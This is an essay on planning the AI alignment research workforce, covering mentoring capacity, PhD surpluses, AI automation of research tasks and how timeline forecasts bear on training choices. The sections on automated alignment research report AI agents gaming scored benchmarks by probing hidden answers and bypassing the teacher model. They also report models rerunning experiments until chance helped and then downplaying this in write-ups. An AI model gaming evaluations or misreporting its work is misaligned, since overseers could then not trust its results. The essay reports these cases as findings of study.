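A busy senior who takes on four newcomers instead of two may give each of them half as much time. If the fraction who become seniors then falls from 25% to 10%, 100 seniors supervising 400 newcomers will produce 40 new seniors, whereas they would have produced 50 by supervising 200. In that case, the seniors have exceeded their supervision capacity, and the extra newcomers have left the field worse off.

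*Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) counts academic researchers as having "survived" if they go on to mentor at least one person, which is close to what f measures. People who trained in small groups survived more often, but among the survivors, those from big groups had more mentees and more citations a year. A larger k may therefore reduce the share of newcomers who become supervisors, although those who do may be more successful.

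It is hard to know whether group size causes these differences, because big groups may attract different people. Chemistry was an exception, where people from big groups went on to have more mentees, possibly because the field is mostly experimental and needs many people to run experiments. Most alignment research is experimental too.

### The opposite danger in universities

American engineering professors train far more PhD graduates than there are professorships to fill. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, found that each professor produces an average of 7.8 PhD graduates over a career, a figure they call the reproductive number, after the term in epidemiology. If the number of professorships stays constant, each professor leaves one vacancy, so only about 13% of the graduates can become professors.

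Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. They divided the number of PhD graduates each year by the number of professors and multiplied by an assumed career of 20 years, which gave an average of 8.1 graduates per professor over a career. A graduate's chance of a professorship fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then stayed between 11 and 12%.

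One objection, raised in the science magazine *Discover*, is that many graduates don't want to be professors, so the right reproductive number is higher than one. Larson and colleagues mention this but do not estimate how many graduates opt out. In a *Nature* survey that Roy and colleagues cite, fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. If exactly half did, each professor could train two people without disappointing anyone, and eight would still be four times too many. Some of the students who didn't want an academic career may have given up on it because the odds were so poor.

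Professors also take on students for their labour, as in biology. Boothby, Milojević and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, argue that this explains the apparent surplus better than a mistaken forecast of academic jobs does. In the publication records of 3.5 million American researchers, about half of the workforce at any time had started publishing within roughly the previous five years, and about 35% had been publishing for ten years or more. These shares hardly changed between 1990 and 2010. A research field can apparently last for decades while most of its juniors leave, so nothing forces it to train fewer.

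Boothby and colleagues also give a formula for growth:

growth = turnover × (replacement rate − 1)

Each year 11% of the academic workforce left, and 1.26 people entered for each one who left (the replacement rate), so the workforce grew by about 3% a year. In alignment, 21% growth with 10% attrition implies a replacement rate of 3.1. While that growth lasts, each senior researcher can train about three successors who will all find posts, but there will be room for only one if growth stops.

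The 100 seniors in the model train an average of 50 people a year, of whom 12.5 become seniors. The field would need 31 new seniors a year to grow by 21% and replace the 10% who leave. Yet 37 or 38 of the 50 trainees do not become seniors and must find junior posts or leave.

Fellowships could also produce a surplus much faster than doctorates do. A MATS mentor who took three fellows in each of the year's three cohorts would train nine a year, more than an engineering professor trains in a career. A fellow who then leaves the field has lost months rather than years, so a high reproductive number does less harm than it does among doctoral students. The harm would be greater if fellows moved from one programme to the next because mentors found their help useful and donors kept paying for it.

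### Stretching the supervision there is

MATS's main remedy is to give part of the supervisor's job to a research manager, who meets each fellow regularly, helps with plans and personal problems, and tells the mentor how the project is going. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, a mentor and fellow now meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research, while the research manager deals with everything else. ERA, a fellowship on existential risk, also separated the two roles in 2023.

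The evidence that research managers free up mentors' time is weak. In the winter 2023–24 survey, the median mentor said research management had raised their output by 10% and given them four more productive hours over ten weeks. Supervising another fellow would have taken about 20 hours. A research manager works with about five mentors and 15 to 20 fellows, according to *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, so the time saved across those mentors would be enough for roughly one more fellow. These figures are self-reported by about 15 mentors, whose average gain was higher, at nine hours.

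Research managers seem to do more for the fellows already in the programme. The median fellow reported ten extra productive hours, and 57% of mentors said they would probably not have given this support themselves. Ethan Perez, the mentor in the first trial, found that the research manager's notes provided almost all the value of individual check-ins. If other mentors can safely cut their meetings from two hours a week to 30 minutes, they could supervise many more people. But MATS alumni got least from mentors who had little time for them, so shorter meetings may make supervision less useful.

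Research managers are scarce too, according to Kidd. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that they need not be excellent researchers, which would let programmes recruit them from a wider group. That is probably right for help with planning and personal problems, although 40% of mentors with a research manager thought theirs would benefit from more research experience.

Peers are another source of help that takes no senior time. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 82% of respondents said their peers had provided a significant part or the largest part of the programme's value, compared with 72% for mentorship. One fellow in the winter cohort whose mentor was not very involved got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager. However, nearly all these fellows had mentors, so the survey doesn't show how well a group of beginners would do without one. Beginners who can find errors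 in each other's code may still all be unsure whether an experiment is worth running.

Some of the people MATS interviewed in 2025 wanted longer placements to help identify newcomers who will need less supervision. They thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. But a longer placement also occupies a supervisor for longer. MATS's extension is a compromise, since fellows see their mentors less often during it. Of the 50 fellows who applied for an extension after the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS had accepted 36 when it reported the results, partly on their mentors' recommendations.

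Others suggested four-week work trials, used only to decide whom to hire. They thought organisations could then assess four to five times as many candidates, but would give up the research that fellows produce. Cutting 12 weeks to four only triples the number, so reaching four to five times would also require shorter gaps between trials or more people in each one. If three months is too short to judge independence, four weeks is unlikely to be enough. A short trial makes more sense as a first stage. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, already does something like this. For the winter 2023–24 programme, Nanda took 30 people through about a month of remote training and a research sprint, then chose ten for the main programme, mainly on how they did in the sprint. To find out how well this works, someone would have to follow up the 20 who were not chosen.

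Standardized references would take the least of senior researchers' time. Employers told MATS that academic references are nearly useless because every professor praises every student. They would rather have a mentor they know give each fellow separate ratings for research taste, speed, communication and independence. This is the employers' opinion, and mentors may be generous too. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors gave the average fellow 8.1 out of 10 when asked whether the fellow should receive support to continue research. Scores will probably rise further if a reference can decide who gets a job.

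MATS could test whether mentors' judgments deserve this much weight. In early 2024 mentors assessed 56 fellows and thought that 77% could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year and 41% could get an offer from a laboratory's safety team. More than two years have passed, so MATS can check what each fellow did. If the fellows whom mentors rated highly did much better than the others, employers could rely on mentors' references, and their senior researchers could spend less time assessing candidates.

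## What automated research does to the demand for people

Newcomers to alignment research spend much of their time running experiments for more senior people, and AI systems can now do a good deal of that work. Employers might therefore want fewer researchers, or they might want more, because each one would achieve more for the same salary.

AI replaces a researcher if it does the whole job to the employer's standard and nobody has to finish or check the work. If it does only part of the job, it makes the person who does the rest more productive. In one laboratory, the same system can replace someone who only runs experiments and help someone who also decides which ones to run.

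### Why higher productivity can cut jobs or create them

Suppose 100 researchers complete 100 studies a year, and AI then lets each of them complete two. The number of researchers wanted depends on how many studies funders buy at the lower price:

- 150 studies ÷ 2 per researcher = 75 researchers
- 300 studies ÷ 2 per researcher = 150 researchers

Employment stays at 100 if funders buy exactly twice as many studies. If salaries were the only cost, each study would cost half as much, and a donor with a fixed budget would buy twice as many. But if a researcher costs $200,000 a year and the AI tools for each one add $50,000, the donor's $20 million employs 80 people, who complete 160 studies. An organisation with a fixed list of tasks would cut more staff. In the earlier example, safety tests of 30 new models a year needed 30 FTEs. If AI halved the time each test takes, they would need 15, unless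 developers wanted more thorough tests.

The more of the work AI does, the more extra research funders have to buy to keep everyone employed:

| Share of each study done by AI | Studies per researcher | Studies needed to keep 100 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 |
| One third | 1.5 | 150 |
| Half | 2 | 200 |
| 80% | 5 | 500 |
| 95% | 20 | 2,000 |
| All | No limit | No number is enough |

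These figures assume that AI's share of the work takes people no time. If AI does 80% of the work on a study, but checking that work takes a researcher half as long as doing it, the researcher still spends 60% of the original time on each study and completes only 1.7 times as many.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

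The United States has about 10% more radiologists than it did ten years ago, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026, 7,469 posts were advertised, and a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000 in one survey, 9% more than the year before. The writer Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, gives a lower figure of $520,000, still 48% above the 2015 average. That rise is only about 4% a year, so the wage test for a shortage would need a comparison with other doctors' pay, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has made radiologists obsolete. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become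 the ultimate case study*.

A radiology residency often takes five or six years. If the country had closed its programmes in 2016, it would by now be missing about five classes. At an assumed 1,000 trainees a year, that is 5,000 radiologists, in addition to the posts hospitals already cannot fill. The programmes stayed open, but a resident physician writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of the forecast.

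Gans separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would do from the advice that followed. The prediction fell within Hinton's expertise, while the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers and regulators would behave. Even the prediction overestimated how broad the technology would be. Most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover part of a day's work.

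Reading images also takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. They spend the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and, for some, performing procedures. By the table above, software that did all of the reading would let each radiologist handle at most 50% more cases. Meanwhile, case loads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage contributed, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI did too, by making scans cheaper and faster to produce.

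Rules also protected the profession. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. A developer that retrains an approved model must seek approval again. Insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients at once.

Hinton has since conceded that he focused too narrowly on image analysis in his 2016 forecast. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he still thinks the forecast was right about the direction, and now says AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

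### How far radiology is a guide to alignment

Gans argues that radiology was so exposed to AI that its survival should reassure people in other jobs. The argument holds for the AI of the past decade, which was good at classifying images, but radiology's survival is much less reassuring about systems that can write code, read papers and plan experiments.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies physicians' labour markets, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, provided AI does not become artificial general intelligence (AGI). That condition is now in doubt. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" that, though the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Latent Space reported in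 September that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks AGI has already arrived.

Alignment research also has few of radiology's protections. Most of it happens on a computer, nobody needs a licence to do it, and no insurer or government requires a person to approve experiments. The AI laboratories that employ many alignment researchers also build the automation tools, so they can use new ones immediately. Laws requiring outside safety audits might eventually create some protected jobs, but only for auditors.

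Forecasting the demand for alignment researchers requires more than forecasting AI's abilities. Even a planner who knew exactly which alignment tasks AI could do next year would need to know what share of the job those tasks make up, how long checking the AI's work takes, and how much more research funders would pay for.

### AI that does alignment research

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an AI agent that corrects safety failures in language models with minimal human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) provided the first detailed comparison with human researchers. The comparison used weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and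 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, sharing their findings and code, reached 0.97 after another five days. The copies worked a total of 800 hours, probably several times as many as the two people did. They cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour including the computing.

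The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had worked on while developing it. When Anthropic tried one of their top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the study's technical account, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that the way they extracted the model's preferences was at fault. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of particular models and data.

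In August, Anthropic asked Claude to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score each method closed. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception it averaged 85%, while six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. But the researchers each had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. For estimating staffing needs, it would be fairer to compare Claude with a researcher who could also run 150 experiments.

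The August methods held up better in realistic conditions. They worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also did research on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours it found a method that closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% closed by the version Anthropic released. This was a different problem from April's, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress. Still, April's failure at production scale now seems a poor reason to expect automated alignment research to stay confined to small models.

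Both studies gave agents problems with a score to raise, and the agents sometimes cheated to raise it. In the April study, one agent ignored the teacher model and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem. Other agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks. In the August study, a monitoring model found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

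Wen and colleagues conclude that the main constraint on alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents cannot game. They want agents to take over well-specified problems so that people can spend more time on vaguer and riskier ones. Someone also has to notice failures for which no benchmark exists. So far, these results suggest large savings on experiments with a clear score but provide little evidence about the rest of the job.

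### Tests on whole research tasks

In October, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two models averaged 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

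A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, since the remaining points may be the hard ones. The models did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about those models. A researcher who missed the mistake would have drawn a false conclusion, and catching it takes some of the skill needed to run the experiment.

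*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch had also already dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch's work is closer to economics and journalism than to alignment, but alignment researchers also have to plan studies and interpret what they find.

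A test closer to alignment's experimental work gave worse results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The better model reached at most 15% of the paper's improvement, after allowing for its slower method. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match its improvement.

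These results differ from Anthropic's partly because the tasks differed. Owen and Bye required something new, whereas an agent can do well on deception benchmarks by refining published methods. On flattery, 98% of Claude's proposals used one published technique.

Choosing a question may be harder for AI than answering one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' proposals with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs won 93% of comparisons, but only Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder at choosing questions, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026). The comparison covers only one scholar in one field, and Hall and Myers also cite analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months and now exceeds experts'.

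AI is also an unreliable judge of ideas. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas and found that automated evaluators agreed with them only weakly. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to a test's setup can reverse a model's verdict. However, a small model trained on the scientists' ratings came close to the consistency of human reviewers, so people may not keep this advantage for long.

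Many scientists still use AI as an assistant. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. When developing a specific question, the academics usually supplied the idea themselves, and they followed up on about a third of AI's answers to clarify, check or revise them. The messages show AI helping people who already have jobs, but can't show whether their laboratories have stopped hiring assistants.

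### What employers expect

The people MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years there would be less demand for junior staff who mainly carry out technical work. They expected to need more people who have good research judgment, can direct AI systems and work well with others. Most of the technical organisations thought researchers who create new agendas would become more valuable within two years.

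Experienced engineers have gained more from AI tools than beginners have. An experienced engineer notices when AI has designed a program badly and tells it what to change, while a beginner often accepts the result, and someone later has to rewrite it. If alignment works the same way, AI will widen the gap between what senior and junior researchers can produce, and employers will have more reason to compete for seniors.

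The interviews predate the 2026 results described above, so the estimate of two to five years may be too slow for experiments with a clear score, although the Epoch tests suggest it isn't obviously too slow for the rest. A MATS respondent later said that laboratories still wanted people to run experiments, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. A fellow who starts now could find a job easily and lose it within a few years.

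### Is training beginners now a waste?

The case against training more beginners has four premises:

1. Beginners contribute mainly by running experiments that someone else has suggested.
2. AI will soon run those experiments as well as a beginner can, for less money.
3. Funders will not buy so much extra research that they still want beginners to help run it.
4. Too few beginners will become senior researchers soon enough to repay the cost of training them.

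If all four are true, the money would do more good if funders spent it on computing or experienced researchers.

The claim about what beginners do is mostly right for their first months, when mentors usually propose the project. The claim about cost is right for experiments that can be scored reliably. The agents in the April study cost $22 an hour, including computing, while a MATS fellow's stipend comes to about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, before computing costs. For less well-defined experiments, whether agents cost less depends largely on how long it takes to find mistakes like GPT-6 Astra's.

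The third premise is harder to judge. Donors with fixed budgets would go on employing people as research became cheaper, and donors may soon have much more money. But they could spend that money on computing and senior staff and still hire fewer beginners. The fourth premise depends on when advanced AI arrives and how long it takes to become a senior researcher, and there are no data on the latter.

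Defenders of training reply that senior researchers acquire their judgment by doing junior work. A researcher who has spent weeks on an experiment that failed because of a badly chosen setting is more likely to recognise the same fault in an AI system's report. If nobody does that work, nobody will be able to check the AI systems once today's senior researchers leave.

This is a strong reason to train some beginners, but not an unlimited number. If 10% of seniors leave each year and a quarter of newcomers become senior, the field has to train 40 people a year for every 100 seniors just to replace those who leave. A field of 1,000 people, a third of them senior, would have to train about 130 a year. To increase the number of seniors by 21% a year, it would have to train about 410, which is still far below the 2,000 or more fellowship completions expected in 2026.

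Automation also removes the early benefit of training newcomers if AI can do the same research they do. Their work then no longer makes up for the time a supervisor spends on them, and the field gains nothing from training them until they become senior.

It is also unclear whether people have to do the junior work by hand to learn from it. A newcomer directing several agents might see 50 experiments succeed or fail in the time it once took to run five. The agents also record their failed attempts, which human researchers seldom publish, so newcomers could study those. But MATS's interviewees described beginners who used AI tools and still accepted bad work. Someone who can't tell why experiments fail may not learn much from watching many of them.

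AI could also acquire the judgment. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little sign that models improved at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. If that is also true of research, people who learn from experience will stay useful longer. But a model doesn't have to learn on the job if its developers can train the next version to have better judgment.

Organisations that know the evidence well are still training people. Anthropic keeps recruiting fellows while it automates parts of their work, and MATS has added its Residency. This is only weak evidence that training beginners is still worthwhile, because fellowships also help organisations find staff, and the Residency is not for beginners.

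### What data would settle it

Employers' hiring records would show whether AI is already replacing beginners. A laboratory could publish how many junior and senior researchers it hires each year and how much it spends on salaries and computing. If its research budget doubled while junior hiring fell, beginners would be losing jobs even though the laboratory was buying more research. If both grew, cheaper research would be creating enough work to keep beginners employed. If junior hiring fell without a larger budget, a shortage of money could also explain the fall.

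Planners also need to measure how often AI can do a whole alignment project. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures this for freelance work. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's, and the index reports the share that are at least as good. The newest models do substantially better than earlier ones. For an alignment version, planners could give AI agents the questions from finished fellowship projects and have mentors grade the AI and human reports without knowing which is which. They should also record how many hours the mentors spend finding errors, since the number of people the work still needs depends on that time.

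Forecasts of when AI will be able to do specific tasks would also help funders plan. In early 2026 an Epoch AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI could write a publishable article from supplied data by the end of that year, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. If laboratories made similar forecasts for alignment tasks and scored them every few months, funders could check whether automation was moving faster than employers expected before they chose the next class of fellows.

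The claim that judgment comes from junior work should be tested in an experiment. MATS could randomly assign willing fellows either to run most of their experiments themselves or to direct AI agents that run them. A year later, it could show both groups the same proposed experiments and AI-written reports, some with hidden errors, and ask which experiments were worth running and which results to trust. If the fellows who had directed agents did as well as the others or better, programmes could let AI do the junior work without losing future seniors. If they did clearly worse, someone would have to pay newcomers to do work that AI could do more cheaply.

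## What slow training is worth when AI timelines are uncertain

A student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish at the end of 2031. An experienced engineer who takes a six-month conversion course can start research next summer. Suppose a planner is sure that advanced AI will arrive at the end of 2030 and that human researchers will be useless from then on. The engineer will do three and a half years of research, and the student will graduate too late to do any. If the arrival date is instead the end of 2038, the engineer will do eleven and a half years and the student seven. The doctorate is then the better choice if it makes the student more than about 1.6 times as productive as the engineer.

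Neither date deserves that much confidence. A planner who spreads the probability over many years gets a steadier estimate of what slow training is worth, because there is always some chance that advanced AI arrives before the student finishes and some chance that it arrives long afterwards.

### What forecasters expect

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that has doubled the pace of scientific and technological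 progress.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company lets its systems improve themselves. In March, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord divides Kokotajlo's probabilities by American presidential term, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

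Forecasts have changed considerably since March. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which gives their forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it for coding. They assumed that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
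|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | About 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, March | Top expert at virtually all mental work | 2027 | 2030 | After 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, August | Automated coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

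In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had not expected this so soon. All six now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI progress. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

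Although Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are changing their minds too quickly. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, and AI that excels at research may still lack the data to master other work. Anthropic may also have sped up partly by giving its researchers more computing power for experiments. Its staff's reports of working up to 12 times faster are hard to believe, because OpenAI researchers' answers to a different question imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

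Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks a plan is bad if it needs until after 2027 to work or if it fails when AI takes longer. Ord's median was still 2038 in July, before METR's estimate appeared.

The past 18 months have favoured the people who expect transformative AI soon. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. But those forecasts were mostly about measures such as test scores and revenue, and predicting these accurately does not show when AI will transform the world.

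The forecasts also change faster than a doctoral student can adjust to them. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029. By April it had moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August to November 2027. A student who chose a doctorate in January because of that forecast would have seen the date move about two years earlier by August.

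### The break-even rule

Ord had put off writing another book because transformative AI seemed too close. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. That chance reduces the book's expected value by 20%, so writing it is still the better choice if a book that arrived in time would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project with immediate effects.

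The same reasoning applies to training. The hazard rate is the chance that AI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If this rate stays at 16%, the chance that AI has still not arrived is 84% after one year, 71% after two and 50% after four, so the median arrival time is four years away.

The formula is simpler with a continuous version of the hazard rate, h, which is 0.173 when the yearly chance is 16%. The chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). Someone who trains for L years and then does v units of research a year can expect to do this much before AI arrives:

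expected research = v × e^(−hL) / h

The factor e^(−hL) is the chance of finishing in time. For someone who finishes in time, AI is still 1/h years away on average, or 5.8 years in this example. A route that takes d years longer multiplies the chance of finishing in time by e^(−hd), so its graduates must be e^(hd) times as productive to compensate. If the median arrival date for AI is m years away, this equals 2^(d/m), so the required productivity doubles with every m years of extra training.

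A five-year doctorate takes four and a half years longer than a six-month conversion:

| Years until the median date | Chance that AI arrives in the next year | How productive a doctoral graduate must be, relative to a convert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 22.6 times |
| 2 | 29% | 4.8 times |
| 4 | 16% | 2.2 times |
| 8 | 8% | 1.5 times |
| 12 | 6% | 1.3 times |
| 20 | 3% | 1.2 times |

Ord's median is 12 years away, and a doctorate could plausibly make someone 1.3 times as productive. The November forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher are close to the first row of the table, where hardly any doctorate would be worth the time. Nobody seems to have measured how productive doctoral graduates in alignment are compared with people who moved in from other fields, so planners have to guess whether a given doctorate is worthwhile.

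The rule also leaves out the research doctoral students do while studying. If they do half as much as a convert in those years, the break-even figure falls from 2.2 to 1.6 when the median is four years away, and from 1.3 to 1.15 when it is 12 years away. But the rule assumes that every student finishes. If a quarter drop out and do no research, the 2.2 figure rises to 2.9. The rule also ignores what converts learn on the job. The graduate has to outdo a convert who by then has four and a half years of experience.

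Some omissions matter less. If researchers from both routes leave the field at the same rate, attrition cancels out. Assuming that every career ends 40 years from now raises the figure for a 12-year median only from 1.30 to 1.34. Costs are easy to add, since a route that costs half as much per graduate needs only half the productivity per graduate.

### When the hazard rate falls

A constant hazard rate cannot produce a distribution as broad as Kokotajlo's. If the median is four years away, a constant rate implies only a 1.3% chance that AI takes more than 25 years to arrive, whereas Kokotajlo put that chance at about 10% in March.

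The hazard rate should fall over time if nobody knows whether a serious obstacle lies ahead. AI companies may need only more of what they are already doing, in which case transformative AI will probably come soon, or they may need a new idea that could take decades to find. Each year without transformative AI makes the second possibility more likely. Ord makes a similar point in a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026). He says that if larger models have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, refining today's methods may not be enough.

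Suppose the hazard rate is 16% a year for four years, as before, and then drops to about 8%. The median is still four years away, but the chance that AI takes more than 25 years rises to 8%, close to Kokotajlo's figure. A convert can expect 8.2 years of useful research instead of 5.3, and a doctoral graduate 5.3 instead of 2.4. To contribute as much as the convert, the graduate would have to be 1.5 times as productive, instead of 2.2 times.

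This result depends on counting every year of research equally, which gives a future where AI takes 30 years far more weight than one where it takes six. A planner might instead care only about having people ready when the decisive work has to be done. For that planner, the student must be twice as productive as the convert to be worth as much, because the student has a 46% chance of being ready before AI arrives and the convert has a 92% chance. The two ways of counting give the same answer if the hazard rate is constant, but they can differ a lot if it falls over time.

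The median and the whole spread of possible dates give answers that differ more for a planner who takes both the November forecasts and Ord seriously. If the planner gives equal weight to a forecast with a median of one year and one with a median of 12, the combined median is 2.8 years away. The rule would then require the doctoral graduate to be 3.1 times as productive as the convert. Using the whole spread lowers that figure to 1.4 if every year of research counts equally and 2.2 if only being ready in time matters. Both are well below 3.1, so a planner who knows only the median will undervalue slow training.

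Timelines could fall in the slower half of that spread even if Ord is wrong about the technology. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown in their forecasts, but they also call for a pause. If one happens, a doctoral graduate would be useful in the years it adds.

### When labour is worth most

So far, we have assumed that a year of research is worth the same whenever it happens. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* gives five reasons why the date matters. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.

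One reason to work later is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then find that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific problem in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

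The other four reasons favour starting early:

- **Course setting** means finding out whether the field is heading the wrong way. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
- **Self-improvement** means gaining a lasting ability, such as a degree. Someone who studies early has more years in which to use it.
- **Growth** means spending labour now to get more labour later, for example by recruiting. Ord thought that an hour of early recruitment could lead to a hundred hours of later work.
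- **Serial depth** means that some work consists of steps that people have to do in order. Ten researchers can't finish a ten-step project in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the last. Ord was least sure of this reason, because examples from business suggested that starting a couple of years ahead might be enough.

Ord concluded that people should begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions, because a field without any research would struggle to attract academics or donors.

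In 2014 this was a strong argument for slow training. Ord cited a survey in which AI experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, so a doctoral student could expect about two decades of work after graduating. The same argument now favours people who can start soon. If such AI is a few years away, research on specific problems is no longer premature, and people have fewer years to use a new skill.

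If the labour that comes from recruiting doubles every three and a half years, and the chance that AI has not yet arrived halves every four, then waiting for the labour to multiply is just about worthwhile. It is not worthwhile if the median time until AI arrives is two years. The three and a half years is roughly McAleese's doubling time for the whole field, and nobody knows how much labour an extra hour of recruiting adds.

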